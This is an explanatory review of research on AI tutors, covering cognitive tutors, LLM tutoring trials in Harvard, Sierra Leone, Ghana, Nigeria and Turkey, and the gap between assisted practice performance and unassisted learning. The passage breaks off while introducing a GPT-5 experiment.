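# Learning gains and harms from AI tutors: the evidence on transfer, overconfidence and cognitive offloading

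## What is an AI tutor, and why is doing well in practice not the same as learning?

An AI tutor is a program that teaches one student at a time by responding to what the student does. It may set a problem, check an answer, explain an idea or offer a hint. Classrooms have had computer tutors since the 1960s, but those that have drawn attention since ChatGPT launched in 2022 run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text to reply fluently to what a person types. An LLM tutor is a program whose makers have set up such a model to teach through dialogue. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ordinary ChatGPT, runs on the same technology but has no instructions to protect the student's learning.

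Students tend to get more exercises right when they have either tool to help them, but they may not be able to do more on their own afterwards. Much of the disagreement about AI tutors comes from treating these two outcomes as the same.

### Tutors before language models

The best-known older programs are the cognitive tutors, which grew out of psychological research on how people acquire skills. Their developers gave each one a model of the skill, which consists of the rules a competent student follows when solving, say, a linear equation, along with the usual mistakes. The student works on screen, line by line. Suppose the problem is 3x + 5 = 20 and the student types 3x = 25. The software compares that line with the ones its rules allow, matches it to a known error (adding 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it) and displays a message that a developer wrote for that error. A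 student who asks for help gets hints in a fixed order, from a general nudge to a last hint that states the step. The software also keeps a running estimate of which rules the student has mastered and uses it to choose the next problem.

To compare such programs, researchers express their effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD is the typical spread of scores on a test. If an exam has an average of 60 and an SD of 20, roughly two-thirds of students score between 40 and 80. A program that lifts the average to 70 has an effect of 0.5 SD. Because the unit doesn't depend on how many marks a test carries, researchers can use it to compare results from quite different tests.

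Tutoring software seems to help more when it checks each step. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, which summarises a 2011 review by Kurt VanLehn, tutors that respond to every step raised scores by 0.76 standard deviations over no tutoring, compared with 0.31 for programs that check only the final answer. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79, only slightly more than the step-by-step software.

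Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, pooled 50 controlled evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems, a class of software that includes cognitive tutors. The median effect was 0.66 SD over conventional teaching, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. But the effect depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used only a locally written test, usually one that fitted the program's aims, and 0.13 SD in the nine that used only standardised tests. The 15 studies of cognitive tutors showed a similar gap, with effects of 0.76 SD on local tests and 0.12 SD on standardised ones.

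The gap has two possible explanations. Kulik and Fletcher lean towards the one more favourable to the software: the local tests asked students to solve problems, which is what the software taught, whereas the multiple-choice standardised tests mostly rewarded recognition. The other is that a test resembling the practice makes the program look more effective than it is. Both are probably true to some degree. The 0.13 on the standardised tests matters to anyone who hopes that tutoring will help students on work the tutor never covered.

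Results also varied with study size and publication status. Evaluations with up to 80 students found an average gain of 0.78 SD, compared with 0.30 for those with more than 250. Published studies averaged 0.67 and unpublished ones 0.46, as one would expect from publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. But the larger studies often used standardised tests, and once Kulik and Fletcher held the type of test constant, the other differences no longer stood out. The comparison group mattered too. In an earlier review of college studies that they describe, students with tutoring software scored 0.86 SD above students who got no instruction, 0.37 above those in ordinary classes, and 0.25 below those who had a human tutor.

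The largest evaluation in their set was a randomised controlled trial (RCT), a study that assigns people or groups to conditions by chance. This makes the groups alike on average at the start, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition if it is too large to be luck. (In a quasi-experiment, the groups formed in some other way, and researchers have to argue that they were comparable.) The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES), which funded the trial, describes it in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, randomly assigned 54 high schools and 68 middle schools either to adopt a cognitive tutor curriculum for algebra or to keep their existing one. After one year the two sets of schools did not differ. In the second year, with a new cohort of students, the high schools with the tutor were about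 0.2 SD ahead on a standardised algebra test. The estimate for middle schools was similar but too imprecise to rule out chance.

The 0.2 figure is a more useful benchmark for LLM tutors than the 0.66, because it comes from ordinary schools and from a test that was not written around the software. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports effects of 0.05 to 0.20 SD for mathematics practice software in field experiments, so 0.2 is at the top of the normal range.

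### What a language model adds, and what it risks

Developers of the older tutors had to write every explanation and feedback rule by hand. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a developer can now make a fluent conversational tutor from a single prompt. The older software could flag 3x = 25 as wrong and show its stored message, but it could not answer a student who typed "why can't I divide by 3 first?" An LLM tutor can answer that question (the student can, as long as they divide the 5 as well), try a second explanation if the first doesn't help, and make up a new example on the spot. Each exchange costs almost nothing, which is the main attraction for school systems that cannot afford human tutors.

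The cognitive tutor contained an explicit record of what the student had and hadn't mastered, which LLM tutors may lack. Of the 88 studies of LLM tutoring that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 included an explicit model of the student's knowledge, and only 14 used it to choose what the tutor did next. An LLM can respond to the conversation without such a record, but fluent dialogue doesn't prove that the help fits the student.

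The more obvious risk is that the model does the student's work. Developers train LLMs to produce correct and complete responses, and a student who pastes in an exercise will usually get a full solution. Good teaching often means holding back the full solution. Some AI tutors therefore have guardrails, which are features meant to keep the student thinking. For instance, the tutor may withhold the answer or require an attempt before it helps. Khanmigo, the tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy, has guardrails of this sort.

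LLMs also make mistakes in confident prose. *Looking Beyond the Hype* (Bauer, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) explains that the models generate likely text, not verified text, so a wrong statement can sound as plausible as a right one. Beginners often know too little to notice. In a Turkish high-school mathematics experiment, students copied a chatbot's flawed answers onto their practice sheets, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. That chatbot ran on GPT-4, and later models are far better at mathematics. But better accuracy doesn't reduce the first risk, and if anything it makes copying more tempting, because the copied answer is now nearly always right.

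### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what one can observe during practice or just after it, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use. Learning can increase even when performance does not. In a 1929 experiment that they describe, two groups studied lists of words until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, and the other continued for the same number of study rounds again. The extra rounds brought no visible improvement because recall was already perfect, but the second group remembered more on tests up to 28 days later.

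Students can also improve faster during practice but learn less from it. People who repeat the same thing in one sitting usually improve faster during that sitting than people who spread the practice out, but they remember less of it later. Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow students down at first but help them in the long run. Bjork and Yan (2016) discuss three: spacing practice over time, mixing different kinds of problems, and retrieval practice, in which students try to recall material instead of rereading it.

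Robert and Elizabeth Bjork offer one explanation for why the effort of recall builds memory. They distinguish how easily something comes to mind at the moment (retrieval strength) from how firmly it is stored in memory (storage strength). A phone number one has just read has high retrieval strength but very little storage strength. In their theory, successfully recalling something adds most to its storage strength when it has become hard to retrieve. When a student reads a finished solution, the steps seem obvious, but the student has not recalled any of them because they are already on the screen.

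Assisted performance is how well a student does while the AI is available. An unassisted test is one that the student takes without it, and only this test shows learning. Bauer and colleagues also argue that good work during an AI-supported task is not sufficient evidence of learning, and that researchers have to show an improvement that persists without the support.

Suppose two groups practise the same algebra for two weeks, one with an AI and one without. During practice, the AI group gets 90% of the problems right and the other group 60%. On a later test without AI, the AI group averages 55% and the other group 65%, with an SD of 20 points. The effect of the AI on learning is (55 − 65) / 20 = −0.5 SD, which puts an average student in the AI group at about the 31st percentile of the other group. Yet a teacher who saw only the practice work would see the AI group 30 points ahead, and a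 researcher who let students keep the AI during the final test might report a large benefit.

Existing research may contain that last mistake. In *The Wrong Test*, the blogger jonjoncardoso (2026) cites figures from Deng and colleagues' review of ChatGPT studies. Of the 51 studies behind the review's estimate of academic performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report which rule they applied.

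Researchers testing AI tutors must also decide whose scores to count, because some students never open the software. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of assigning students a tutor, whether or not they use it. In their two-year trial of Khanmigo, Oreopoulos and Low report an intent-to-treat effect of about 0.08 SD in the second year, which includes students who left the remedial sessions partway through. They estimate 0.14 SD for students who took part for the full year. The smaller number is usually the relevant one for a school deciding whether to adopt a tutor, because the school cannot guarantee that students will use it.

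### The assistance dilemma

More difficulty is not always better, however. A student who doesn't know enough to get past the first line of an algebra problem can spend twenty minutes on it, learn nothing and come to dislike the subject. But students who are given the whole solution skip the steps they would have learned from. Researchers who study cognitive tutors use the term "assistance dilemma" for the question of how a teacher or program should balance giving information against withholding it.

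Human tutors face the same problem. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) describe a 1975 study in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. The children learned most from tutors who adjusted their prompts to give the child just enough information for the next move. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the complete assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, which the original researchers called "disastrous".

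Programming a tutor to give just enough help is hard because the right amount changes with the student. A fully worked example can be the best help for a beginner, who needs to see how a solution goes. A week later, it may not help the same student because she could now write the solution herself.

Students don't reliably solve the dilemma for themselves either, and they didn't before LLMs. The last hint in a cognitive tutor states the step, and many students worked this out and clicked straight through to it. In *The Help Tutor*, Roll, Aleven and McLaren cite a 2006 analysis in which 30% of all student actions were help requests in rapid succession, too fast for anyone to have used the hints in between. Some developers responded by making the software pause before it displayed the last hint. A general-purpose chatbot gives the solution to the whole problem after one request, whereas the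 tutor's last hint gave only one step.

### Cognitive offloading and what it can displace

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. It is ordinary behaviour, and Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), give the example of setting a phone reminder for an appointment. At school, it can be harmless or harmful depending on what the lesson is meant to teach. Suppose a physics student learning how force, mass and acceleration relate has to find the acceleration of a 1.7 kg trolley under a force of 5.3 newtons. If she uses a calculator for the division, she still practises the physics. If she asks a chatbot to decide which forces act on the trolley and write down the equation, she has offloaded the physics. In a lesson on long division, using the calculator would offload the skill she is there to learn.

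Lodge and Loble (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, likewise separate beneficial from detrimental offloading. According to Hardman's summary in *The "Cognitive Offloading" Paradox*, the difference lies in what students do with the mental capacity they have freed. The physics student benefits from her calculator if she spends the spared effort on the forces rather than on her phone. This criterion is sensible but hard to apply, since a teacher can't see where the effort went. A teacher can, however, check later whether the student has the target skill without the tool.

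Such a check can measure retention or transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as maintaining knowledge and skill over weeks, months or years. The World Bank's *Is AI making us smarter or just making us look smart?* gives the example of an imaginary class that averages 90% on the day of the lesson and 60% a week later; the second score measures retention. Transfer is the ability to use what one has learned in situations that differ from the practice. A student who practised 3x + 5 = 20 and can then solve 4x − 7 = 21 shows near transfer. If she also realises, unprompted, that she can use a linear equation to work out when one phone contract becomes cheaper than another, that is far transfer. A tutor might well improve near transfer without improving far transfer.

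Calibration is how closely students' judgement of their own knowledge matches their test results. A student who expects 80% on a history test and gets 55% is poorly calibrated, and overconfident. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude that people often misunderstand how they learn, so they misjudge their progress and manage their studying badly. People tend to take smooth practice as a sign of learning, as Soderstrom and Bjork also found. This gives some reason to expect overconfidence when an AI supplies the answers, because practice then goes very smoothly.

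Self-regulation is the broader skill of managing one's own study, which includes planning it, monitoring it, changing course, persisting, and asking for help at the right moment. For example, a student revising for a chemistry test might notice that she keeps getting the mole calculations wrong. She sets aside the topics she already knows, tries two of the calculations unaided, and only then asks for a hint about the step she can't do. A human tutor or a well-designed guardrail might have led her to do much the same. An ordinary chatbot will produce the whole calculation as soon as she asks, so she has to make herself try the problems first.

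## Do tutors built for teaching raise achievement?

Developers can instruct a model to withhold answers so that students don't have to rely on self-discipline to try a problem first. One of the largest reported gains from such a tutor comes from an introductory physics course at Harvard.

### A lesson at home against a lesson in class

*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports a crossover trial with 194 students. The researchers split the students at random into two groups, keeping together those who usually worked together in class. In the first week, one group studied surface tension at home with an AI tutor while the other studied it in class. In the second week, the groups swapped methods and studied fluid flow. Students took a short test before and after each lesson. The figures below come from this preprint; *Scientific Reports* published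 the final version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, in 2025.

The class was a more demanding comparison than a lecture would have been. An instructor introduced each activity, students worked on it in small groups with help from staff, and the instructor then went over the difficulties. Students at home had the same worksheet and watched the same introductions on video.

The tutor ran on GPT-4, with standing instructions (a system prompt) that students didn't see. The researchers instructed the model to keep replies to a few sentences and give away only one step at a time. If a student asked for the answer, the model was to encourage an attempt first, though a student who insisted could still have it. The researchers also put a full step-by-step solution to every question into the prompt, so that GPT-4 could explain from a correct answer instead of having to solve the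 physics itself. They found that a prompt alone couldn't reliably lead students through a question with several parts, so they built a platform that presented the parts in order. Building the platform took several months, and writing the prompts for a lesson took a few days.

The median score before the lessons was 2.75 points. Afterwards it was 4.5 for the AI group and 3.5 for the class, gains of 1.75 and 0.75 points, which are the basis for the widely repeated claim that students learned "more than twice as much" with the tutor. The mean scores afterwards were slightly closer, at 4.4 for the AI group and 3.6 for the class (Harvard Gazette, 2024). After adjusting for earlier physics scores and other differences, Kestin and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.63 SD, which would move an average student to about the 74th percentile. They think the true effect is larger, because some students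 with the tutor reached the top of the scale and the test couldn't measure any further gain. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with about 60 minutes of teaching in class.

This is a strong result for a single lesson, but students took the test immediately afterward, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. The study covered only two topics, and its students attended one of the most selective universities in the world. The preprint also compares 142 scores from AI lessons with 174 from classes, although 194 students completing both would have produced 194 of each. If the missing AI scores came disproportionately from students who struggled at home, the reported gap between AI lessons and classes is too large.

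It is also hard to say which part of the package worked. Kestin and colleagues mostly credit personal feedback on demand, along with students' freedom to set their own pace. But students at home with the video, the worksheet and printed solutions could also have set their own pace, and the trial had no such group. The researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce material before class, which would free class time for harder problems, and advise against replacing the class with it.

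### Gemini in ordinary mathematics lessons

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a longer trial in less favourable conditions, in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning, the Gemini chatbot's study mode. Within each school and grade, they randomly assigned about half of the mathematics classes to use it, while the rest had ordinary lessons. The trial included 48 classes, and 1,423 pupils took both the initial and final tests.

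For eight weeks, teachers were to use Gemini in two of their four weekly mathematics periods, or 90 minutes a week. They planned these lessons themselves and wrote the opening prompts that pupils typed in. The teacher introduced the topic, and pupils then worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing while the other took notes. A class discussion and a summary followed. The sessions replaced ordinary mathematics periods, so extra teaching time can't explain the result.

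An outside company wrote and scored the tests. Half the questions covered material from the trial period, and half covered broader or earlier content. After adjustment for starting scores, pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. That is slightly above the usual range for mathematics practice software, but the estimate is highly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Without the adjustment, the estimate is 0.216, and chance could account for it.

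The effect also varied widely by grade and starting level. Grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 pupils did slightly worse than their comparison classes. The estimated benefit was about 0.45 SD for pupils who started one standard deviation above the average, but only about 0.06 SD for those who started one below it. Google suspects that motivation, digital skills and reading hold weaker pupils back, although pupils who started with better reading scores didn't benefit more from Gemini.

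Google DeepMind (2026) announced the result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. A modest gain can equal more than a year of typical progress where pupils normally learn very little in a year, as in many low-income countries. In this trial, the ordinary classes improved by less than 0.01 SD between the two tests.

It is unclear how much of the 0.258 gap is due to Gemini, because the Gemini classes also got shared devices, work in pairs and lessons with a fixed structure, which the ordinary classes were not told to copy. The teachers' training can't explain the gap by itself, since they all attended the same one-day session before they knew which classes would use Gemini. Google describes the intervention as an integrated approach in which the teachers were essential. Chat records suggest that the model behaved like a tutor, since 76% of its messages contained guiding questions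 and 2% contained direct solutions, as classified by another Gemini model. But because pupils shared devices, the researchers couldn't link chats to individual test scores.

Google was testing its own product, which is a reason for caution. But it published its analysis plan in advance, and the company that scored the tests didn't know which pupils had used Gemini.

### Extra hours in Ghana and Nigeria

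Two other African trials gave the AI group extra time on the subject. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, studied Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Rori resembles the older tutoring software more than the Harvard tutor does. It has more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions, and a pupil who gets stuck sees a hint and then a worked solution. Rori uses language models to interpret what pupils type and to chat with them about the mathematics or their goals.

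The researchers randomly assigned five schools in Ghana to use Rori and six to continue as before. All the pupils had the same curriculum and number of mathematics lessons, but those in the Rori schools also spent two half-hour sessions a week with the tutor during study hall. Between February and August 2023, their scores on a 35-question test rose by 5.13 points, compared with 2.12 in the other schools, a difference of 0.36 SD.

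That figure is less certain than the significance test implies. Henkel and colleagues assigned whole schools, 11 in total, but their test treated 477 pupils as independent cases, even though one good head teacher or one disrupted term can affect a whole school. About 30% of the Rori group missed the final test, compared with 20% of the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. The researchers argue that this doesn't affect the estimate because they measured each pupil's improvement, but it would if the absent pupils were the ones who would have improved least. Everyone from grade 3 upwards took the same test, and some older pupils had full marks before the trial began, so the test could have missed gains among the strongest pupils.

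*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school English programme in Nigeria for the World Bank. Students used Microsoft Copilot, a free general-purpose chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. The lesson guides turned it into a tutor with prompts that asked it to help students work things out instead of simply answering. Students aged about 15 in nine schools in Benin City worked in pairs for up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. A teacher supplied the first prompt and walked round keeping pairs on task, but did no direct teaching. Students in the comparison group had volunteered for the same programme but lost the lottery for places, and got only their normal lessons.

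The programme's headline effect is 0.31 SD on a test of English, AI and digital skills. The comparison group had less reason to know about the last two, and the effect on English alone is 0.24 SD. The effect of 0.21 SD on the schools' own end-of-term English exam is more persuasive, because the researchers didn't write that exam and it covered much more than the twelve sessions. As in Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more.

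Only 64% of students offered a place and 50% of the comparison group took the final test. De Simone and colleagues recalculated the effect under pessimistic assumptions about the missing students, and it stayed positive. But without one school, Idia College, which supplied a third of the sample, the headline effect falls from 0.31 to 0.16 and becomes hard to distinguish from chance. According to the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), analysts at the bank have verified the computations, which makes a calculation error unlikely but doesn't solve the problem of missing data. The projection that a full school year of sessions would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD is less defensible, since it assumes that the thirty-sixth week would help as much as the sixth.

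Neither trial shows what the same hours would have achieved without a language model. De Simone and colleagues cite a 2019 study in India in which after-school teaching with older adaptive software raised mathematics scores by 0.37 SD and Hindi scores by 0.23 SD over four and a half months. The Nigerian gain in English is about the same size as the Indian gain in Hindi, though it took only six weeks. Some of the Nigerian gain must come from up to 18 additional hours of English with a teacher in the room. Henkel and colleagues argue that the schools they work with can't afford longer teaching hours or human tutors, so the realistic alternative to an hour with Rori is an hour without it. That justifies using their trial to guide policy, but it doesn't show that the conversation with the AI produced the gain.

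### Trials that found no advantage

*Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026) compared two versions of a conversational tutor with a search tool. The 124 participants, adults recruited online who all had a background in biology, studied how cells divide by meiosis. Everyone watched the same 15-minute video and then had 15 to 25 minutes with the same textbook and one of the three tools. One version of the tutor answered questions with text and pictures from the book, and the other used text only. The search tool highlighted relevant passages and figures but did not explain them.

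On a ten-question test immediately afterwards, participants averaged 7.24 with the tutor that included pictures, 6.77 with the search tool and 6.55 with the text-only tutor. Only the difference between the two tutors was statistically significant. Participants found the text-only tutor more engaging and easier to use than the search tool, even though its users scored lowest. People using search edited their notes about 11 times, compared with about seven for each tutor group, so they may have put more of the material together themselves. The text-only tutor was also at a disadvantage because seven of the ten questions involved visuals.

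The group using the tutor with pictures scored 0.47 points, or about 0.45 SD, higher than the search group, which would be a large effect if it were real. With about 40 people in each group, the trial was too small to tell whether the tutor was better than search.

In *AI-Supported Data Analysis Boosts Student Motivation and Reduces Stress in Physics Education* (Henze, Lademann and colleagues, 2026), fifty trainee teachers analysed data from two pendulum experiments, some with a chatbot called ExperiMentor and the others with Excel (details in the preprint by Henze, Bresges and Becker-Genschow, 2024). ExperiMentor offered hints and relevant formulas, asked students what they wanted to do next, and avoided giving complete solutions. Both groups followed the same step-by-step task sheets on paper, which the researchers collected before an 18-question test. Both groups improved, with no significant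 difference between them, although the chatbot group enjoyed the work more and thought its method more effective.

A trial of fifty people is again very small, and will miss a true effect of 0.4 SD more often than it detects one. The semester-long randomised trial in *AI Tutors in Higher Education* is harder to dismiss as too small, since it included about 450 undergraduates. Its tutor drew its answers from approved course material and had no significant effect on achievement, interest, confidence or engagement. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) also found no exam benefit at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, they report that earlier access to a tutor was associated with better homework but not with better exam results.

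### What the successful trials share

In all four successful trials, someone chose in advance what students would work on. The tutors also tended to guide students before giving a solution, and most of the students had a set time for using them. These are plausible reasons for the gains, but some trials without a gain had the same features.

| Trial | Extra time for the AI group? | Who set the tasks? | Did the AI hold back solutions? | Effect on scores |
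|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues, Harvard | No | Course instructors | Yes, one step at a time | 0.63 SD |
| Google, Sierra Leone | No | Class teachers | Mostly | 0.26 SD |
| Henkel and colleagues, Ghana | Yes, one hour a week | Rori's curriculum | Until after a hint | 0.36 SD |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Yes, up to 18 hours | Lesson guides | Prompts asked it to | 0.24 SD (English) |
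| Taneja and colleagues, online | No | Researchers' learning objectives | No | No significant difference from search |
| Henze and colleagues, Cologne | No | Researchers' task sheets | Yes | No significant difference from Excel |

ExperiMentor came with assigned tasks, a supervised session and a rule against full solutions, but students who used it did no better than students who used a spreadsheet. One likely reason is that the Excel group had the same task sheets. Comparison groups in the successful trials got less of what the tutored students got. In Nigeria they got nothing extra, and in Sierra Leone they had neither the devices nor the new lesson format. If good task design accounts for much of the gain, an AI tutor will look most effective when the comparison group doesn't have well-designed tasks.

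*AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics* (Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared a worked example delivered by a chatbot with a matched static version and found no clear additional benefit from the conversation. When 46 students could later choose their materials for a homework assignment, most used only the static version, and at most 8% in any group relied on the chatbot version alone. The Harvard study lacked this comparison, and the result suggests that its prepared solutions may have mattered as much as the dialogue. This isn't proof, because the physics, the students and the chatbot were all different.

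Careful preparation may also matter less now than it did when the Harvard researchers had to work around a 2023 model's errors. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring, for students preparing for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Each AI tutor had only two prompts, one for planning lessons and writing problems and one for teaching, and no instructor-written solutions. Human tutors taught one-to-one by video call. AI and human tutors produced equivalent learning gains, defined as a difference of less than 0.25 SD either way. A UK classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), likewise found that Google's LearnLM helped students correct mistakes as well as human tutors did.

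Reviewers disagree about this evidence. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) calls the evidence for LLM tutors "discouraging" so far, while Adak and colleagues give "a conditional yes" to the question of whether they teach. The second reading fits these trials better, because the gains in Sierra Leone and at Harvard came without extra teaching time. But an effect of 0.63 SD from one lesson is a poor guide to what a school should expect. Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,440 secondary students, larger than any of those in the table. Offering students a chatbot tailored to their curriculum raised scores on an immediate test by 0.06 SD, mainly by raising module completion by 9.7 percentage points. A generic chatbot lowered completion by 5 points.

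## What happens to students' own problem solving when the AI is taken away?

Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte compared a tailored chatbot with a generic one. Most trials compare a single AI tool with ordinary teaching, so they can't show how much the tool's guardrails matter. A trial at a Turkish high school gives better evidence on this, because the researchers gave some classes a guarded version of GPT-4, others a nearly unguarded one, and the rest no AI. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that students with the nearly unguarded version did better than the no-AI classes while they had it, and worse once it was taken away. The details below come from their 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which has the same headline results.

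### One model, two prompts

The trial ran in the autumn of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes across grades 9, 10 and 11. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. The teacher began each session by going over a topic the class had already studied and solving an example or two on the board. Students then worked through practice problems and, after that, took an exam without books, notes or laptops.

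Only the practice period differed between groups. Students in the control classes had their textbook and notes. The other classes also got laptops that opened directly to a chat program, which was GPT Base in some classes and GPT Tutor in others. Both programs looked the same and ran on GPT-4.

Teachers wrote each exam problem to match a practice problem. In one grade 11 session, students practised finding the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The exam then asked for the line through (1, −2) perpendicular to −x + 2y = 4. A student who understood the practice problem needed only one more fact, about the slopes of perpendicular lines. The exam therefore tested near transfer, minutes after the practice.

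The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classes to the three conditions, as far as the timetable and the supply of laptops allowed. Their main analysis covers 839 students. It leaves out the honours classes, which the school doesn't fill at random, and students who didn't complete a survey. Graders from outside the school marked the papers, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

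GPT Base's prompt gave GPT-4 little more than the problem, the goal of tutoring the student through the solution, and a direction to follow the student's instructions carefully, so students who asked for the answer usually got one.

GPT Tutor's prompt was much longer. Under its general rules, GPT-4 was to be encouraging, ask what the student had done so far and where they were stuck, and wait for a reply before helping. It was to point out and explain any mistakes. Its hints were to start small and become more informative only if the student still struggled, and they could go as far as the next step. It was never to give the full solution, even if the student tried to talk it out of this rule, but it was to say whether an answer the student typed in was correct.

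The rest of the prompt was specific to the problem and used material from teachers at the school. For the parallel-line problem, it gave the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and four steps for reaching it: find the slope of the given line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have equal slopes, write the equation through the given point, and simplify. It also listed likely mistakes and how to respond to each. For example, a student who gives the slope as 2 has read off the number in front of x without rearranging the equation, so GPT-4 was to warn them that the equation wasn't yet in the right form. If a student hadn't started, GPT-4 was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

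### Better practice, worse exams

The table shows the control group's average marks out of 100, and those marks with the estimated effect of each program added.

| Group | Practice (with AI, if any) | Exam (no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Control: textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Bastani and colleagues report these effects as percentages of the control group's marks. GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%, but GPT Base lowered exam marks by 17%. Because the problems were hard and the control group's marks were low, the 17% drop amounts to about 5 points out of 100. That is a loss of roughly 0.2 SD, as large as the gain the RAND trial found for algebra software in high schools after two years.

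The size of the harm depends on the analysis. The researchers had planned in advance to report a simple difference between group averages, which shows a fall of 3.5 points, or 11%. The 17% comes from a model that also adjusts for students' earlier grades, their teacher, the grader and other differences. The fall was 4.1 points when the researchers added further adjustments, and 6.9 when they included students who had skipped the survey. All these falls are statistically significant. The evidence for harm in this school is therefore good, but its size is better described as between a tenth and a fifth than as 17%.

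GPT Tutor's guardrails removed the harm but didn't raise exam scores. During practice, its students had help based on expert notes for every problem and earned more than double the control group's marks. In the exam, they did about as well as the control group, who had practised with a textbook. The registered comparison gives a 95% confidence interval from 3 points worse to 1.8 points better, so any benefit was probably small.

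This may be partly because GPT Tutor told students whether their answers were right. They could type in an answer, learn that it was wrong and try again before writing anything on the practice sheet, whereas control students had no such check. That would raise practice marks a great deal even if students understood no more than before.

The Harvard physics tutor had similar features and did raise scores, but its students were learning the material for the first time. The Turkish students were revising topics they had already covered in class and that their teacher had just explained again, so a tutor had less to add. The prompt may also have been too simple. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the team had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering", in a single school and subject.

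Both programs also narrowed the spread of marks within classes during practice, but in the exam the spread was no narrower than in the control classes.

### Copying, or wrong answers?

GPT Base could have harmed students in two ways. GPT-4 made many mistakes in mathematics in 2023, so its explanations might have taught students wrong methods. Students might also have copied its answers and skipped the work that would have prepared them for the exam. Bastani and colleagues call this using the AI as a "crutch" and argue it was the main cause of the harm.

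Some of the researchers' evidence comes from GPT-4's errors. They asked GPT Base "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method 42% of the time, and the right method with an arithmetic error 8% of the time. The researchers then checked whether students did worse on the problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong.

During practice, the AI's arithmetic errors and wrong methods lowered students' marks by similar amounts. High-school students should be better at spotting an arithmetic error than a wrong method, so if they had been reading the solutions, the arithmetic errors should have lowered their marks less. Most students seem not to have been reading them. Wrong methods seen in practice had no clear further effect on the matching exam problem, which suggests that students hadn't absorbed those methods either.

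The chat logs support this account. In the first session with GPT Base, 38% of students' first messages about each problem were the pasted question and 29% were requests for the answer. The pattern was similar in the fourth session, at 26% and 36%. With GPT Tutor, pasted questions fell from 31% to 13%. By the last session, the most common first message was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help solving the problem (22%). Students with GPT Tutor also sent more messages per problem than those with GPT Base and spent about two minutes longer using it in each session.

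The logs are strong evidence of widespread copying with GPT Base, but they are less informative about GPT Tutor. Asking GPT Tutor for the answer didn't work, so students had to type something else, and a message such as "the answer is 456" may be a guess that the student wanted to check.

GPT Base's wrong methods could still account for part of the harm, because their effect on exam marks was estimated imprecisely. When the researchers allowed for GPT Base's error rates, the estimated harm on problems it always got right was 3.5 points, which chance could explain. On those problems, GPT Base raised practice marks about as much as GPT Tutor did. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them. A fourth group, using a chatbot that gave full and correct solutions on request, would have separated the effects of accuracy and withholding.

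Students who copy from today's more accurate chatbots are like that missing fourth group, and the Turkish trial gives only weak evidence about what happens to them.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model and easier problems. It reports three online experiments with 1,222 adults in total, each lasting roughly 10 to 15 minutes. Participants in the AI group had GPT-5 in a chat window next to each problem. The chat already included the problem, so they didn't have to paste it in. After a set of practice problems, the researchers removed the AI, and participants had three more problems to do alone. The control group had no AI for any of the problems. Anyone could skip a problem, and the researchers used these skips to measure persistence.

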